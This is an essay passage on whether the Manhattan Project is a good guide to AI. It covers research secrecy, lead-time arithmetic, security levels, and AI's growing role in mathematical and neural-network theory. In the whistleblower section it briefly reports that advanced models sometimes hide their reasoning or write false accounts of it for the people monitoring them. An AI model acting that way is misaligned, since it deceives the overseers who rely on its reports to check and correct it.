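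Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy has already become more influential than any other. Merging AI projects and gathering their scientists at a secure site would mostly make that analogy harder to resist. The merged project would still have no agreed test for AGI and no way to calculate how much work remained, so its planners could learn very little from the Manhattan Project's timeline. They could learn more from how hard it was for outsiders to question that project's purpose.

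### If AI does the research

Groves needed tens of thousands of workers, and the scientists among them had to understand what they were doing. AI companies may soon need far fewer people. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month. Growth can't continue at that rate for long, since a year of it would mean a 4,096-fold increase, but it shows how quickly the work is changing. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain can fire people it distrusts because AI does most of their work.

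A RAND report explains why research secrets are harder to protect than model weights. A company can keep the weights in a few guarded places, but its researchers' knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. If AI did more of the research, fewer people would need to know the secrets.

The simple model of lead time gives a rough idea of what this is worth, starting from the earlier example of 18 months for leaks, 12 for rediscovery and an expected lead of 7.2. Suppose the leak rate is proportional to the number of people who know, and the company cuts that number from 2,000 to 50. Leaks alone would then take 18 × 40 = 720 months, and

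expected lead = 1/(1/720 + 1/12) ≈ 11.8 months

But the rival can automate its research too. If automation doubles its rate of rediscovery, the expected lead falls to 1/(1/720 + 1/6), or just under 6 months, which is shorter than it was before anyone automated research.

The calculation probably makes small teams look more secure than they are. The spy Klaus Fuchs worked on implosion and would have been on any list of people who needed to know. Automation also makes a single theft more damaging, because a thief who takes a model that can do AI research also gets much of the skill needed to build a better one. Aschenbrenner says this kind of theft worries him most.

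Companies are not yet ready to stop such a thief. RAND's framework matches five levels of security to five levels of attacker. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of over 50 participants who are still drawing up a plan for the highest level. In the talk *Security*, one of the group's leaders said the group aims to make that level available to American laboratories within three years.

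AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the secure buildings that defence organisations use now, which have armed guards, no phones and no connection to outside networks. It expects an AI Manhattan Project to need even more security. Aschenbrenner wants equally strict protection for the computers that run finished models. A company can't easily disconnect those computers from the internet while selling the models' answers to millions of customers. It could disconnect them if it used the models only internally, which would remove one of the main practical obstacles to a sealed laboratory.

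With fewer people on a project, fewer could tell the public about it. The public knows about the argument over unreleased models because more than two dozen people talked to a reporter. California's protection for whistleblowers does little good if the only employees who understand a project are a handful of its most committed supporters. Even they might not understand it. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to check what the company's model does in one day, so they use an older model to help supervise it. Real developers already have a similar problem. Mills's sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it for the people monitoring them.

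### Whether AI can supply the missing theory

AI systems can now do mathematics at the highest level. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard puzzles, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Later that month OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Dan Kagan-Kans recounts this in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026).

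In both cases people had already worked out what to prove. Physicists had written down Yang–Mills theory decades earlier and had used theories of that kind to predict the results of experiments. The theory of trained networks is at an earlier stage. Simon and colleagues list open problems that are partly about finding the right concepts. For example, researchers talk about the "features" a network learns but have no agreed mathematical definition of a feature. Many suspect that training favours simple solutions, but they don't know whether to measure simplicity by the size of the weights, the length of the shortest description or something else.

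Logic alone can't settle such questions. Carnot reasoned well about heat engines but assumed that heat was indestructible, and it took Joule's experiments to show otherwise. An AI system could likewise prove many theorems about a definition of simplicity that has nothing to do with real networks.

AI could also run the experiments. Small networks are cheap to train and easy to measure, so this field may suit automated research better than most. The largest models are harder to study because only a few companies can afford to train them.

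Several results from 2026 show where the theory stands and what AI contributes to it. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, settled how many layers a common kind of network needs. Its basic unit, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. One layer of these units can find the larger of two numbers, since

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

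A network can find the largest of 1,000 numbers by comparing them as in a knockout tournament, with one layer for each of the ten rounds. Mathematicians had conjectured that every network needs at least as many layers as rounds. Other researchers, with the help of computers, then found a two-layer network that handles twelve numbers, which would take four rounds. Brunck and colleagues proved that two layers are enough for any quantity of numbers, and for anything else a ReLU network can compute.

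We can infer little from the result about the networks that people train. One of the two proofs uses about 929 million geometric pieces to build the answer for ten numbers, whereas the tournament needs nine comparisons. The theorem also does not cover which of the possible networks training will find.

AI did part of the scientific work in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026). In 2021, one of its authors had shown that the loss for a certain training problem is well behaved when averaged over unlimited data. People conjectured that year that with limited data there would be false low points where training could get stuck. The team suspected this was true but couldn't prove it. In August 2026 they asked ChatGPT to test the conjecture numerically. The experiments convinced them, and ChatGPT then suggested looking for the false low points in a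 thin shell around a particular sphere, which became the basis of the proof.

Other work falls further short of a theory of real models. *Deep lifts* (2026), which used AI to help with its proofs, explains how networks can do well on new examples even when their weights are picked at random from all those that fit the data. The paper acknowledges that this is "an unrealistic learning rule". In *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026), two models, given a single attempt, failed to prove a theorem about learning that a person had already proved. AI then helped find a shorter argument.

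*Unified Dynamics of Training, Learning, and Inference in Neural Networks* (2026) comes closest to automating the whole research process. One author directed AI agents, which designed and ran experiments on six network systems and derived most of the ten mathematical results. The paper presents these results as fundamental relations between training, learning and inference. This claim needs outside confirmation, particularly because the same agents wrote the small-network tests that check the mathematics.

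People may also struggle to read a theory that AI writes. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) had language models re-prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. The models were more likely to depart from Euclid's approach on propositions with more complex proofs, and changing the instructions made little difference. A safety inspector has more reason to want to understand a formula's derivation than an engineer, who could use the formula without following it. Simon and colleagues argue that people will need a readable theory unless they are willing to let AI systems police themselves.

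A useful theory might also remain secret. The companies with the best AI researchers, human or artificial, have the largest models to experiment on, and a formula that predicts which designs will work would be very valuable to them. Outside forecasters might learn that a company had such a formula only by noticing that its training runs rarely failed.

Developers still seem to lack such a theory. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). If someone calculated a scaling law's exponents from a description of the training data, or correctly predicted a new ability before any model had shown it, that would be a sign of real change. Developers would also need fewer trial runs before a large training run.

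A mature theory of AI would make the bomb project a better guide to AI than the disappearance of either of the other two differences would. The physicists of 1941 could forecast a date for the bomb because they could list most of the remaining steps and estimate how long each would take. AI forecasters with a mature theory could do the same, but they would still have to decide which abilities count as the goal, and their cost estimates would probably be wrong.
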